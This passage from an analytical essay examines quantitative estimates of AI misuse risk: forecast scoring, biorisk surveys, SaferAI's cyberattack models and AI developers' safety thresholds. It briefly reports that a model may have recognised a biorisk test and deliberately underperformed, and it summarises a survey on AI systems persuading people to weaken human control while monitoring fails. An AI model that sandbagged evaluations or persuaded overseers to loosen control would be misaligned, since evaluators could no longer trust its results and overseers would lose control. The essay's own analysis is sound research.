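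Narayanan and Kapoor ask how many forecasts we would need before F had a 95% chance of outscoring G. The two differ only on the 1% of events whose true probability is below 1%, and even there their scores are close. Averaged over all events, F's advantage is on the order of 0.01², or one in 10,000, under the logarithmic rule. Under the Brier rule, which uses squared errors, it is about 0.01³, or one in a million. Individual scores vary by chance far more than that. The number of forecasts needed grows with the square of the ratio of this variation to F's advantage, so it is on the order of a hundred million under the logarithmic rule and a trillion under the Brier rule.

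These totals depend heavily on the assumption that F and G predict different events. If they answer the same questions, most of the luck affects both scores equally and cancels. About 100,000 questions would then be enough under either rule, and only about 1,000 of them would concern events with a true probability below 1%. A tournament that asked only about such rare events could tell F from G with roughly 1,000 questions. That is more than the 380 in the study of geopolitical forecasts, but not impossible. The claim that overestimates of rare events are "empirically undetectable" is too strong for fields with many rare events to ask about.

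Forecasts of an AI-assisted epidemic are hard to test because there are too few events to score them against. The quartiles in the second survey were 1% and 0.005% a year. If these risks stayed constant, it would take about 300 years without a large human-caused outbreak to favour the lower figure by 20 to 1, and a better scoring rule can't shorten that time. Scores on other rare events would help only if forecasters who were good at judging industrial accidents, for example, were also good at judging terrorists.

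### From extinction to misuse

Kapoor has also criticised the evidence on biological misuse. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2025), a review he co-authored, called existing studies immature and often speculative. It first appeared in December 2024, before the surveys, the model and the trial, so it did not assess them.

The objection that there is no reference class applies only partly to misuse, because past epidemics provide one for the number of deaths. It is strongest against Righetti's figures for how many people would try to cause an epidemic. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) points out that the rate of sophisticated modern biological attacks is effectively zero, so experts have to reason about attacks that haven't occurred.

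Theory is similarly limited. Epidemiologists have models of how diseases spread that are at least partly based on observation, but nobody has a theory that predicts how many people will want to start an epidemic. Multiplying six factors makes a forecast's assumptions visible, but it doesn't provide such a theory.

Forecasts of an AI-assisted epidemic are hard to score, but some of the steps leading to one can be tested. A trial can measure within months what novices achieve with AI. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves accept forecasts of AI milestones, since forecasters can build a track record on them. The novice trial tested such a milestone, though it also showed how far the milestone is from the harm itself. On the related question of elicitation, Jackson and colleagues write that even the human baseline for judging other sources of forecasts is uncertain, because groups of human experts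 disagree with each other.

Public legitimacy matters here too, but how much depends on the policy. A rule that sellers of genetic material must check their customers places no burden on most people, and a government could defend it without claiming to know whether the yearly risk is 0.3% or 0.03%. But the institute's package of safeguards also assumed that companies keep their most capable models closed. Narayanan and Kapoor had this kind of restriction in mind, since it would burden people who benefit from open models. Those people could reasonably ask for a stronger justification than the median of a group whose estimates differ by a factor of 200.

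Some people consider the harm of extinction almost unlimited because it would prevent all future lives, and on that view even a tiny probability of it can outweigh everything else. This part of the original argument doesn't apply to an epidemic that kills two million people. That harm is terrible but finite, so its probability has to be reasonably high to justify a burdensome policy. The size of the estimate therefore matters more for misuse than for extinction, and its unreliability is a bigger problem.

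### A reply in defence of numbers

Molly Hickman, then at the forecasting platform Metaculus and previously at the Forecasting Research Institute, replied that Narayanan and Kapoor make predictions of their own. They write that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction, and they recommend policies that suit a range of possible estimates. She asks how much the risk would increase and what range they mean. Without numbers, readers will fill in their own, as Kent's colleagues did with "serious possibility".

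Second, she argues that a forecast helps most when it includes how the forecaster would respond to news. In her example, one person puts the risk of extinction from AI at one in a million and another puts it at 10%. Both consider what they would think after an AI-assisted cyberattack that shut down the US power grid for a day. The first gives such an attack a 1% chance, so she would be shocked by it and would raise her estimate of extinction risk to one in a thousand. The second gives it an 80% chance and would go only to 10.2%. The two now know they disagree about an event that could happen before extinction, and they can watch for it.

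The example contains a mistake, because a 1% chance of arriving at an estimate of one in a thousand already makes the overall risk at least one in 100,000, ten times the first person's estimate. As with Bunn's miscalculation, readers can find the mistake only because the estimates are given as numbers. The biorisk surveys used the same technique when they asked about epidemics under different test results, and there was a similar tension between the answers. Experts put the risk at 1.5% if AI achieved a certain test result, while other respondents put it at 0.3% after AI had achieved it.

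Narayanan and Kapoor also complained that a repeat of the extinction tournament might give different numbers. Hickman considers this an advantage, because forecasts should change as the world does. On Metaculus, the estimated chance of a Russian invasion of Ukraine rose from 34% in mid-December 2021 to 70% on 11 February 2022, two weeks before the invasion, while news outlets were still publishing contradictory verbal predictions. This example supports forecasting wars, where new evidence arrives every day. There is rarely new evidence about an AI-assisted epidemic, so a change in that forecast may instead reflect who answered the survey.

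Hickman's last argument is that if progress in AI repeatedly surprises someone, people should trust that person less about its dangers. Parry and colleagues provide a small test of whether such a record can settle how large those dangers are. Among the 15 respondents who had predicted the novice trial most accurately, the original median estimate for a human-caused outbreak was 0.18%, not far from the whole sample's 0.3%. The middle half of the group's answers ran from 0.01% to 0.725%, so even these respondents disagreed by a factor of more than 70.

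## Nine models of AI-assisted cyberattack

Cyberattacks happen every day, so estimates of their damage should be easier to check than forecasts of an epidemic. In December 2025 SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management, published nine quantitative causal models of attackers who use AI. The attackers range from an amateur who sends phishing emails to a state agency that steals weapons designs. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) explains how the team built the models and presents the results.

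The method has six steps. The analysts choose scenarios, split each one into factors, and estimate every factor for attackers without AI. They then pick measurable signs of AI ability, such as scores on a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks), ask experts how each factor would change at different scores, and combine the answers into a distribution of yearly damage. Human experts estimated the effect of AI for only one scenario, ransomware against a small enterprise. For the other eight, SaferAI used language models to simulate experts.

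### Ten criminal groups with 200 attempts each

The attackers in the ransomware scenario are a group of about ten people with roughly $1 million. They are "affiliates", meaning they use ransomware supplied by a larger criminal operator. They enter a company's network through a flaw in its software, copy its data and lock its files, then demand money to unlock the files and keep the data private. Each victim is a company with 75 to 250 employees, and the group hopes for an average ransom of about $100,000.

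Nobody keeps a register of such groups. Murray and colleagues therefore started from a rough total of affiliates and narrowed it down.

| Who is counted | Assumption | Number left |
|---|---|---|
| Affiliates of eight ransomware operators | 150 for each of the top three, 50 for each of the others | 700 |
| Those that are ten-person groups | About a third | 200 |
| Those that attack companies of this size | 40% | 80 |
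| Those that both steal and lock data | 40% | 32 |
| Those that get in through a software flaw | 29% | about 10 |

The team's 90% range is 1 to 40 groups. Several of the inputs could easily have been different. The team uses 40% as the share of groups that both steal and lock data, but it also quotes reports in which 83% to 96% of ransomware cases involved data theft. Using 90% instead would give 21 groups. The team also estimates that about 80 operators were active but counts the affiliates of only eight.

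The number of attempts per group was harder to estimate. Murray and colleagues concluded from the working time an attack takes that a group could realistically manage at most 150 a year. Records of past attacks suggested 350. The team chose 200 as the most likely value, with a range from 75 to 500, even though 200 exceeds their own limit. One published count of ransomware attempts worldwide would imply about 160,000 a year for every person in the business. That count probably includes every automated scan, so estimates depend heavily on how analysts define an attempt.

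To estimate the probability that an attack succeeds, the team used MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of 14 goals that attackers pursue during a break-in. It included only goals where failure would ruin the attack, and assumed that the group must achieve all of them. The six least certain steps have baseline probabilities between 30% (the chance that the victim pays) and 80%. Their product is about 3.3%. At that rate, ten groups making 200 attempts each would collect about 66 ransoms a year, or $6.6 million, and the victims would also have to pay for recovery.

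### From test scores to criminal abilities

SaferAI wanted a model that analysts could update whenever a new AI system appeared, without consulting the experts again. In their methodology paper, Murray and colleagues hope to be able to say, for example, that if a system scores above some level on a benchmark, we can be 90% confident that expected annual damage will exceed $1 billion.

The team looked at more than 20 cybersecurity benchmarks and chose two. Cybench consists of 40 puzzles from hacking competitions, and the team measured difficulty by how long the fastest human competitors took to solve each one. BountyBench uses real software flaws for which companies paid rewards. Its tasks have no natural order of difficulty, so the team had a language model rank them in four ways, merged the rankings, and asked an expert to check part of the result.

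The experts estimated the effect of an imagined AI system that could solve every task up to a certain difficulty and none beyond it, rather than the effect of a percentage score. Real systems don't behave like this. The best BountyBench result available to the team came from an OpenAI coding agent that had found five of the flaws, ranked 3, 5, 29, 35 and 41 out of 47 in difficulty. The team added these ranks to get 113. The ranks from 1 to 14 add up to 105, and including 15 would exceed 113, so the team treated the agent as able to solve the 14 easiest tasks. The agent had solved only two of those, along with three much harder ones.

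The human experts had considered only five of the BountyBench tasks, so the team had to use the hardest of the five with a rank of 14 or less. Murray and colleagues say in the text of their appendix that they used a task ranked 13th, but the task they name is ranked 16th in their table. If the table is right, their rule required the next easier of the five, which is ranked 3rd, and the human estimate for AI of late 2025 describes a more capable system than the rule allows.

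Neither benchmark measures how well an AI system deceives employees or negotiates a ransom, so the experts had to infer such abilities from coding tasks. The results for "state-of-the-art" AI also become outdated quickly. On Cybench, GPT-4o solved 12.5% of the tasks in May 2024, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 55% of the 37 tasks that its developer tested in 2025, and stronger systems have appeared since. Once a system solves every task, the estimated risk reaches its maximum, however much AI improves afterwards.

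### Fifty judgments from each expert

SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. Each was asked for 50 sets of estimates, covering ten factors at five levels of AI ability, with a best guess and a range for each. To limit the work, the team left out steps that already succeed at least 85% of the time. After the first round, the experts discussed their reasons in an online workshop led by superforecasters, and then each gave final estimates alone.

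Much of the discussion was about criminals rather than AI. Some experts doubted that better AI would create many new ransomware groups, because the main obstacle is being accepted by an operator. One operator, LockBit, had demanded a one-bitcoin deposit from new affiliates. Others thought newcomers could manage without an operator by using old, public ransomware code. AI might save a group enough time to carry out many more attacks, but more attacks would also attract the police. The experts disagreed especially strongly about whether a system good at programming would also be good at getting victims to pay.

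Their estimates differed far more for quantities, such as the number of groups or the damage per attack, than for probabilities, and the spread in quantities grew as the benchmark tasks became harder. This may reflect real doubt about what advanced AI would do, but Murray and colleagues point out that probabilities have a ceiling. A step that already succeeds 70% of the time can improve by a factor of 1.43 at most. If AI made all six uncertain steps certain to succeed, the overall chance of success would rise about thirtyfold, whereas the questionnaire allows an expert to predict a hundred times as many groups. The agreement on probabilities is therefore weaker evidence of shared knowledge than it appears.

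The team also checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their estimates were far from the group's average, as one might expect if they knew their colleagues disagreed. The correlation averaged 0.38, but varied from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another. Some experts apparently adjusted their ranges to the disagreement, while others were just as certain when their estimates were far from the average. One expert gave a figure three times lower than the baseline, apparently after overlooking the baseline. Another gave the same estimate for every level of AI ability.

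### How random sampling combines the answers

Multiplying the best guesses would give a misleading total, because the ranges are lopsided. The number of groups might be 9 lower than the best guess of 10, or 30 higher. For quantities, the team used a PERT distribution, a humped curve between a minimum and a maximum, whose mean is

mean = (minimum + 4 × most likely value + maximum) / 6

If 1 and 40 were the absolute limits, the mean number of groups would be 13.5, not 10. The same calculation gives a mean of 229 attempts per group. The expected number of attacks is then about 3,100 a year, compared with 2,000 from the best guesses.

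Monte Carlo simulation combines the experts' distributions for all the factors. A computer picks one of the nine experts at random, draws a value for each factor from that expert's distributions, and multiplies the values to get a yearly damage figure. It repeats this many times, and the figures form a distribution of yearly damage.

Drawing every factor from the same expert preserves part of the correlation between factors. Suppose one expert expects 10 groups with 200 attempts each, and another expects 40 groups with 500 attempts each. Their totals are 2,000 and 20,000 attempts, which average 11,000. If the computer mixed the two experts' answers freely, the average would be only 8,750, because it would often combine one expert's high figure with the other's low one. But the computer still draws each expert's factors independently, so it leaves out any correlation between the errors in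 one expert's answers.

The final distribution describes uncertainty about the *average* yearly damage. If 10% of the samples are above $1 billion, the experts collectively put a 10% chance on the long-run average exceeding $1 billion. This is different from a 10% chance of that much damage next year, because damage in a single year can be far above or below the average. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't model extreme events separately.

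### Uplift in seven of the nine scenarios

In seven of the nine scenarios, the expected damage was higher with AI of late 2025 than without it. It rose again for a hypothetical system that solves all the benchmark tasks. The amateur phishing scenario had the largest increase at the late-2025 level, but otherwise Murray and colleagues found no clear relation between the attackers' skill and the uplift. The team had chosen only scenarios in which it expected AI to make a noticeable difference, so an increase in seven of the nine is less striking.

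The team compared the logarithms of the changes in each factor to estimate how much each contributed to the increase. If AI doubles the number of attackers and quadruples the chance of success, the damage rises eightfold. Since 2 is 2¹, 4 is 2² and 8 is 2³, the number of attackers accounts for one-third of the increase and the chance of success for two-thirds. By this measure, no single factor was the main cause across all the scenarios, and the number of attempts per attacker was not the largest contributor in any of them.

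Two pairs of scenarios tested whether AI would help attackers take on bigger targets. The ransomware pair showed no clear sign of this. For sabotage of power companies, the number of attackers rose more for large targets than for small ones, but the number of successful attacks rose less.

Uncertainty also increased with AI ability in nearly every model. In the scenario with human experts, the mean lay above the range containing the middle half of the results because a small share of very high samples pulled it up, as in the example of four uncertain factors. The experts had seen what current AI could do, but they had to guess about a system that solves every task.

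### Language models in the role of experts

SaferAI created the simulated experts by giving Claude Sonnet 4.5 five professional roles, such as malware analyst and network defender. It tested them on the small-enterprise scenario, where it could compare their answers with those of the nine people. Their probability estimates were within 6% of the human estimates on average and never more than 15% away. Their estimates of quantities were often lower, by up to 70%.

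Moderate differences like these compound when the factors are multiplied. If the simulated experts put the number of groups, the number of attempts and the damage per attack each at half the human figure, their total is one-eighth as large. In the actual comparison, the human experts predicted much larger increases in total risk than the simulated experts did, in some cases more than ten times as large.

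The simulated experts agreed with one another more closely than the people did, and they gave narrower ranges, especially for advanced AI. Their uncertainty didn't grow steadily with AI ability and was lowest for AI of late 2025. They sometimes gave a lower estimate for a system that could solve more tasks, although they had been told that it could do everything the weaker system could.

Narrow ranges can change the direction of a result. Suppose the baseline number of attackers is 10, with limits of 1 and 40, so the mean is 13.5. A simulated expert then estimates that AI would raise the number to 11, with limits of 9 and 13. The new mean is 11, so the calculated change is a 19% fall, although the expert predicted a 10% rise. If this happens to three factors, the total falls by 46%.

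Murray and colleagues believe that something like this contributed to the two scenarios in which AI appeared to reduce the risk, espionage by a leading state and ransomware against a large enterprise. The simulated experts also argued that AI tools of the time would mislead skilled attackers or slow them down, which is a real reason for a decrease. The published results don't separate the two causes. Murray and colleagues recommend their results for "relative and directional analysis", but in these two scenarios an artefact of the ranges may have affected even the direction.

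The simulated experts' certainty looks like false precision. One language model played all five roles, so their agreement is hardly independent evidence, and a narrow range is difficult to justify when their totals differ from those of human experts by a factor of ten. Their central estimates might still be closer to the truth, because they are more cautious, and human forecasters greatly overestimated how much AI would help novices in Active Site's laboratory trial. A simple improvement would be to make the ranges around the simulated experts' estimates at least as wide as the differences between the human experts.

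### Defenders who never respond

The models assume that attackers get better tools while defenders change nothing. Murray and colleagues defend this as a starting point because they expect attackers to adopt AI faster than defenders. But a similar assumption, that attackers would not adapt, weakened the 2006 bioterrorism assessment. A company that loses money to ransomware will probably buy better protection, and may use AI to find its own security flaws before criminals do.

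In its models, the team also assumed that criminals have unrestricted access to the AI system. Safeguards that stopped half of them would reduce the uplift. The team could represent this with one more factor, but left it out because people could still get around the safeguards of leading systems.

An entirely new type of attack poses a different problem, because its baseline is zero and any multiple of zero is zero. If no amateur has ever attacked a uranium-processing plant, for example, analysts would have to estimate the number of future attackers without a baseline, as Righetti had to do for people who might start an epidemic. Murray and colleagues say that attacks nobody has thought of would need a different approach.

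They advise readers not to base decisions on the exact figures, and SaferAI had not yet checked the models against real incidents when it published them. Checking them is possible but difficult. Murray and colleagues cite reports by Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency payments, which show that ransomware payments exceeded $1 billion in 2023 and then fell by about 36% in a year. If AI had raised payments by 50% in a year when other causes cut them by 36%, the total would have stayed almost the same. Annual totals could therefore show that a prediction of a tenfold increase was wrong, but they are of little use for testing a prediction of a 50% increase.

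### Asking for the parts or for the total

Critics of the SaferAI approach doubt that multiplying so many factors improves the estimate. They would show experts a new AI system and everything testers have learned about it, then ask directly how much damage it will cause in a year. Experts who have seen detailed tests of a system know far more about it than they could learn from two benchmark scores. They can also allow for reactions that the models omit. A very profitable attack attracts more criminals, large losses make companies spend more on defence, and a government may step in if the damage becomes severe.

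The critics also object to treating agreement on narrow questions as a strength. Suppose two experts agree that AI will double the chance that an attack succeeds. One thinks the higher profits will also double the number of groups, so the damage will quadruple. The other thinks companies will respond by buying better backups, which will cancel the effect. SaferAI's formula forecasts twice the damage from either expert's estimate. Neither expert believes that forecast, and its range doesn't show their disagreement about how the factors interact.

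SaferAI's researchers reply that experts find narrow questions easier, and that some older research on elicitation also found better results when people estimated the parts of a problem separately. If the question is broad, one expert may be thinking about hospitals and another about shops, and nobody could learn anything about AI from the difference between their totals. A detailed scenario ensures that they answer the same question. It also shows where the risk comes from, which a defender needs to know before deciding what to protect. The researchers accept that interactions between factors matter, but representing them would require more estimates, and the experts already have 50 to make.

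Bunn and Mueller split the same risk into different steps, and their dispute shows why the reply is somewhat persuasive. SaferAI avoids that problem by giving all the experts the same steps, but its questionnaire then doesn't let them dispute the steps themselves. For example, they can disagree about the number of groups, but they can't say that this number depends on last year's profits.

An experiment could show which method is more accurate. Researchers would randomly assign experts to estimate either the parts or the total for quantities that become known within a year, such as the ransom payments traced in one country, then compare the errors over enough questions. The result would apply most directly to familiar attacks. Still, if the detailed method did worse where good records exist, there would be little reason to trust its totals for attacks that lack such records.

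An easier test, which doesn't require outcome data, would be to have the same experts estimate the parts, then the total, and explain any gap between their total and the product of the parts. If they agreed on the parts but gave very different totals for the same detailed scenario, the critics would be right that the formula hides disagreement. If their totals converged once they had read the same scenario, much of the original disagreement would have come from interpreting the question differently. The epidemic forecasts come close to such a comparison, but the survey's total included laboratory accidents and Righetti's model did not.

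SaferAI's researchers would like to use both methods and compare them. That seems right, because the methods are useful for different purposes. A regulator who wants to know the total damage should give more weight to direct estimates until someone has shown that the formula accounts for the important reactions. But a single total is almost useless to a security company deciding which step of an attack to block.

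A survey on a different subject supports parts of both arguments. Levy, Yang and Pelrine (2026), in *AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control*, asked eight researchers to rank five scenarios in which an AI system persuades people to weaken their control over AI. The participants disagreed so much that almost every scenario received every possible rank. They had also estimated separate factors, so Levy and colleagues could trace the disagreement largely to one factor, how effective the persuasion would be. For one scenario, estimates of how much the persuasion would raise the chance of a bad decision ranged from less than 5 percentage points to more than 30. Some of this difference arose because participants interpreted the question differently. Those with low estimates tended to assume that monitoring would stop the attack, while those with high estimates tended to assume that monitoring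 had already failed. An earlier version of the survey had asked about every variable, which participants found exhausting. Another had asked for a single overall judgment, which was also too demanding and did not explain the rankings. With only eight participants, the statistics are weak, but the researchers did learn from them what to measure next.

### How far the comparison with nuclear power holds

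SaferAI presents its models as a first attempt in the tradition of WASH-1400, whose methods engineers spent decades improving. The comparison is fair as a defence of publishing imperfect numbers. Because SaferAI published its assumptions, outsiders can see that it counted eight operators out of about 80, or that it may have used the wrong benchmark task. SaferAI also warns readers not to rely on its exact figures, which is more careful than the government was in 1975.

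The comparison gives much less reason to expect that the estimates will become reliable. Rasmussen's team had records of failed parts and the plans of a reactor, which showed how those parts were connected. SaferAI has no such records for the most important part of its models, because no one has measured how much more often a criminal group succeeds when its AI system can solve the 14th task on a list. SaferAI uses experts' answers in place of failure rates, and it takes the order of the steps from a general catalogue instead of the plan of a particular network.

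Pumps also stay much the same for decades, so each year of operation adds to the evidence about them. Criminals change their methods, and AI systems improve within months. By the time analysts have collected good data on attacks that used AI from late 2025, attackers will be using newer systems. Refining the estimates for the old systems would help with the new ones only if the relation between benchmark scores and damage stayed the same, and no one has tested whether it does.

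In principle, the cyber models are easier to test than the reactor study's core-melt estimate, which was too low for the operating record to confirm. In SaferAI's baseline, the groups in the ransomware scenario make about 2,000 attempts a year, so a few months of good records could show whether about 3% of them end in a payment. But the records are incomplete, because criminals mostly publicise their successes, some victims keep quiet to protect their reputation, and companies can't report attacks they never noticed.

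## Risk numbers in AI safety thresholds

AI developers must decide which safeguards each new model needs even though estimates like SaferAI's remain untested. They mostly base these decisions on capability thresholds, which each company words differently. The table paraphrases the main misuse thresholds of Anthropic (maker of Claude), OpenAI (maker of ChatGPT) and Google DeepMind. Anthropic's come from the July 2026 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* quotes the others, which date from April 2025 (OpenAI) and September 2025 (Google DeepMind).

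| Threshold | What a model must be able to do | Describes | Left to judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, known weapons | Significantly help people with basic technical training to obtain and use chemical or biological weapons that could do catastrophic damage | Ability | "significantly", "serious potential" |
| Anthropic, novel weapons | Replace the rare specialists a well-resourced team would otherwise have to recruit | Ability | "functionally substitute" |
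| OpenAI "High", biology and chemistry | Give novices meaningful help that enables them to create a known threat | Ability | "meaningful" |
| OpenAI "High", cyber | Automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of relevant software flaws | Ability | "reasonably hardened" |
| Google DeepMind, biology and similar weapons | Help actors with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm "at severe scale" | Harm | "severe" |
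| Google DeepMind, cyber | Help with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm "at severe scale" | Harm | "sufficient", "severe" |

Only Google DeepMind's thresholds are about harm, so only they require an absolute estimate of risk. But they don't specify a number of deaths or dollars, so two evaluators could agree on an estimate and still disagree about whether the harm is severe. Anthropic's and OpenAI's thresholds describe abilities, which are easier to test, but somebody still has to decide when help becomes "significant" or "meaningful". People can interpret these words differently, as members of Sherman Kent's board did with "serious possibility".

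The companies also measure uplift from different baselines. OpenAI compares a model's help in biology with the tools available in 2021. For novel weapons, Anthropic suggests a comparison with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. The baseline for Google DeepMind's cyber threshold is a world without generative AI. The same model can therefore provide more uplift under one policy than under another.

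Such differences led to different requirements for two models released in April 2026. In tests on a simulated company network where a full attack takes 32 steps, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the attack in 2 of 10 attempts and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in 6 of 10. OpenAI classified its model as High and added safeguards. Anthropic's policy required no cyber safeguards for Mythos Preview, even though it did better in the tests, because Anthropic had postponed setting a cyber threshold in 2025 and dropped the category in February 2026. Anthropic could still take precautions voluntarily, but outsiders could not hold it to any commitment to do so.

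According to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act define catastrophic risk as a material contribution to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage. These definitions specify how severe the harm must be but set no numerical limit on its probability. Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" for larger dangers, such as existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems, and addresses the legal definitions in separate documents. An attack that killed 60 people would count under the California law but might not under Anthropic's policy.

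### The uplift levels of 2.8 and 5

Anthropic has used numbers to decide whether a model is near a threshold. Its May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 describes a test in which Anthropic gave groups of 8 to 10 people up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only the internet, while the others also had a Claude model without its safeguards. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans.

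The control group scored 25% on average, the Sonnet 4 group 42% and the Opus 4 group 63%. Anthropic calculated uplifts of 1.70 for Sonnet 4 and 2.53 for Opus 4. According to its threat analysis, an uplift of 5 or more would create significant additional risk, and one of 2.8 or less would keep the risk acceptable. Opus 4's uplift was within the acceptable range, but Anthropic considered it too close to the limit to rule out the need for stricter safeguards.

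Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, object that it is unclear where these levels came from. Anthropic also didn't publish the grading rubric. Ho and Berg add that with a control score of 25%, a fivefold uplift would require a score of 125%, which is possible only if scores can exceed 100%. The card doesn't give the range of possible scores.

Anthropic also expresses the upper level as a "raw uplift" of at least 0.8. If this means a gap of 80 percentage points, the two forms agree only when the control group scores 20% and the AI group 100%, so the level for significant risk would be a perfect score. With a 20% control score, the lower level of 2.8 would correspond to a gap of 36 points, and the gap for Opus 4 was 38. On this guess, which readers shouldn't have to make to understand a safety threshold, the model was below the acceptable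 level when measured as a ratio and just above it when measured as a difference.

The trial was also too small to place Opus 4 reliably on one side of 2.8. Anthropic reports plus or minus 13 points on both averages. The most favourable reading is that the 13 points describe the spread between individual participants. Even then, with nine people in each group, the 95% range for the uplift of 2.53 runs from about 1.8 to 3.6, which is too wide for the second decimal place to be meaningful.

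A bigger gap in the argument is between a better written plan and a greater risk of attack. Anthropic acknowledged that it was unsure how uplift on a test translates into the real world, and that its best estimates relied on a probabilistic model. Such a model needs a baseline, because five times a negligible risk may still be negligible. If uplift in the trial carried over exactly to the yearly probability of an epidemic, a fivefold uplift would raise Righetti's baseline of 0.15% to 0.75%. A quarter of the surveyed forecasters put the baseline at 0.005% or lower, and the same uplift would raise 0.005% to only 0.025%. The relative levels of 2.8 and 5 therefore depend on an absolute estimate that outsiders can't inspect.

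Laboratory evidence gives some reason to doubt that the uplift carries over. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes a 2024 pilot in which eight people carried out basic laboratory procedures. The pilot found no sign of uplift, although everyone did surprisingly well, including those with only the internet. Active Site's much larger trial later failed to show that AI helped novices complete the core tasks.

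Anthropic's numbers are easy to criticise partly because it published them. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) lists one such trial for Anthropic and none for six other developers, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind. It lists none for Meta either, though Ho and Berg mention one for Meta's older Llama 3 model. Ho and Berg found ten biological evaluations for Anthropic's Opus 4 and four for OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini.

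### Stricter safeguards for Claude Opus 4

The other tests of Opus 4 didn't settle the matter. On one long virology task it scored 83%, above the 80% that Anthropic treated as a sign that a model needs stricter safeguards. On another it scored 72%, in a middle range that required further evaluation. It did better than experts on 17 of 33 questions about biological weapons, far short of the 27 that would have caused concern. Some other tests, such as the one in which biosecurity experts questioned the model, had no numerical threshold, and Anthropic had to use judgement to combine all the results.

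Anthropic released Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a package of stronger protections against misuse and theft of the model. It said at the time that it had not yet determined whether the model needed them. Perrigo's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic* reported the chief scientist's view that the newest models might be able to help would-be terrorists make biological weapons. That possibility is enough under Anthropic's policy, which requires the company to upgrade its safeguards if a model reaches a threshold, or if the company hasn't established that the model is sufficiently far below it.

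Under this rule, a developer can decide without estimating the risk. The rule is reasonable when safeguards are a small burden compared with the harm they might prevent. Anthropic's probably were, since they targeted a narrow class of weapons-related requests and the company could remove them later. Ho and Berg similarly thought Anthropic was largely justified because the danger was plausible, although they found that existing tests were not strong evidence that AI can enable amateurs to make such weapons. The rule would be much harder to defend for a more burdensome measure, such as withholding a model, because nobody can rule out every plausible danger.

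A second document from the same month, Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), explains why the company set no numerical target for the safeguards themselves. The company argued that it was "difficult to identify a quantitative or precise target" because nobody could base an estimate of the risk's size on solid real-world statistics or confidently quantify the expected damage. Anthropic instead chose the qualitative standard of identifying the most likely paths to harm and putting significant obstacles in them.

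The two documents don't strictly contradict each other, because one compares groups in a trial and the other concerns the absolute risk of a catastrophe. But the uplift levels came from an analysis of what would create "significant additional risk", and the safeguards report calls it infeasible to state that kind of quantity with confidence. Anthropic may have thought a rough model was good enough to choose a cautious cut-off but too weak to publish as a forecast. That would be sensible, though others could check it only if they had the model. Four months later, Anthropic wrote in a footnote that its staff were still debating whether anyone could meaningfully estimate the size of the risk.

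### The judgements on CB-1 and CB-2 in 2026

By 2026 Anthropic was calling its threshold for known chemical and biological weapons CB-1 and its threshold for novel ones CB-2. In April of that year it kept the CB-1 safeguards for Claude Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview, and judged that neither model had crossed CB-2.

At that time, CB-2 covered models that could "significantly help" threat actors such as moderately resourced teams with expert support. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* quotes Anthropic's admission that, if this wording was taken at face value, Opus 4.7 and "many models already" gave such help. Anthropic called this a very literal reading that did not match the risks its policy was about, and said it would probably revise the wording. Anthropic also found it hard to be confident whether a model passes CB-1.

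Anthropic (2026) revised the CB-2 threshold on 26 May to more closely track the danger it had in mind. A model now crosses the threshold if a well-resourced team could use it to do what would otherwise require one of a small number of world-leading specialists. In its notes, Anthropic suggests that the team would have millions of dollars, that the pool of specialists would number a few hundred, and that the weapon could do at least as much damage as COVID-19.

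The new text is clearer about who the attackers are and what they lack, so experts have a more definite question to answer. But after seeing how its models performed, Anthropic replaced a test they arguably met with one that is harder to meet. The change may have corrected a poor description of the danger, or it may have moved the threshold so that the models wouldn't cross it. Outsiders can't easily tell which, because neither version states the level of risk it is supposed to represent. If Anthropic had written in 2025 that CB-2 stood for, say, a 1% yearly chance of a pandemic-scale attack, the figure would have been uncertain, but readers could have asked whether the new wording matched it better.

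The evidence behind these judgements is also thin. In a separate series of trials, Anthropic measured an uplift of 1.82 for Opus 4 and 1.97 for Opus 4.5, just under a preset signal of 2. It then judged Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* notes that Anthropic reported these small-sample results without confidence intervals, so the rise towards 2 and the later decline may both be noise. The decline may also have occurred because Opus 4.6 recognised the test and did worse on it than it could have.

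Anthropic's policy no longer specifies which test results would show that a model has crossed a threshold. The company says AI is developing too fast for that, and instead asks for a strong argument that the model is safe. It concedes that developers may differ greatly on what makes a good risk assessment, and would prefer third parties to judge. It also publishes Risk Reports, which it says quantify risk across its released models. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* welcomes the transparency but notes that the reports still rely largely on what the company says about itself.

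### From a $500 billion baseline to $67.9 billion of added damage

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, published in July 2026, proposes minimum thresholds that would apply to every company. For misuse, it converts abilities into expected harm by multiplying attempts per year, probability of success and harm per success, much as SaferAI does. The researchers add up the uplift from all types of attack, then multiply the total by an exposure factor that depends on how the company releases the model. The factor is 1 if anyone can pay to use the model online, 2 if anyone can download it, and between 0.001 and 0.09 for vetted customers, depending on the attacker.

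They take their baseline from a 2026 study by Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti, who put the worldwide damage from cybercrime at about $500 billion a year, with a 90% range from $100 billion to $1 trillion. The study combined British and American victim surveys with data on security spending. Its total includes the cost of defence but leaves out stolen intellectual property and damaged reputations. By comparison, the losses that victims reported to the FBI in 2024 came to $16.6 billion.

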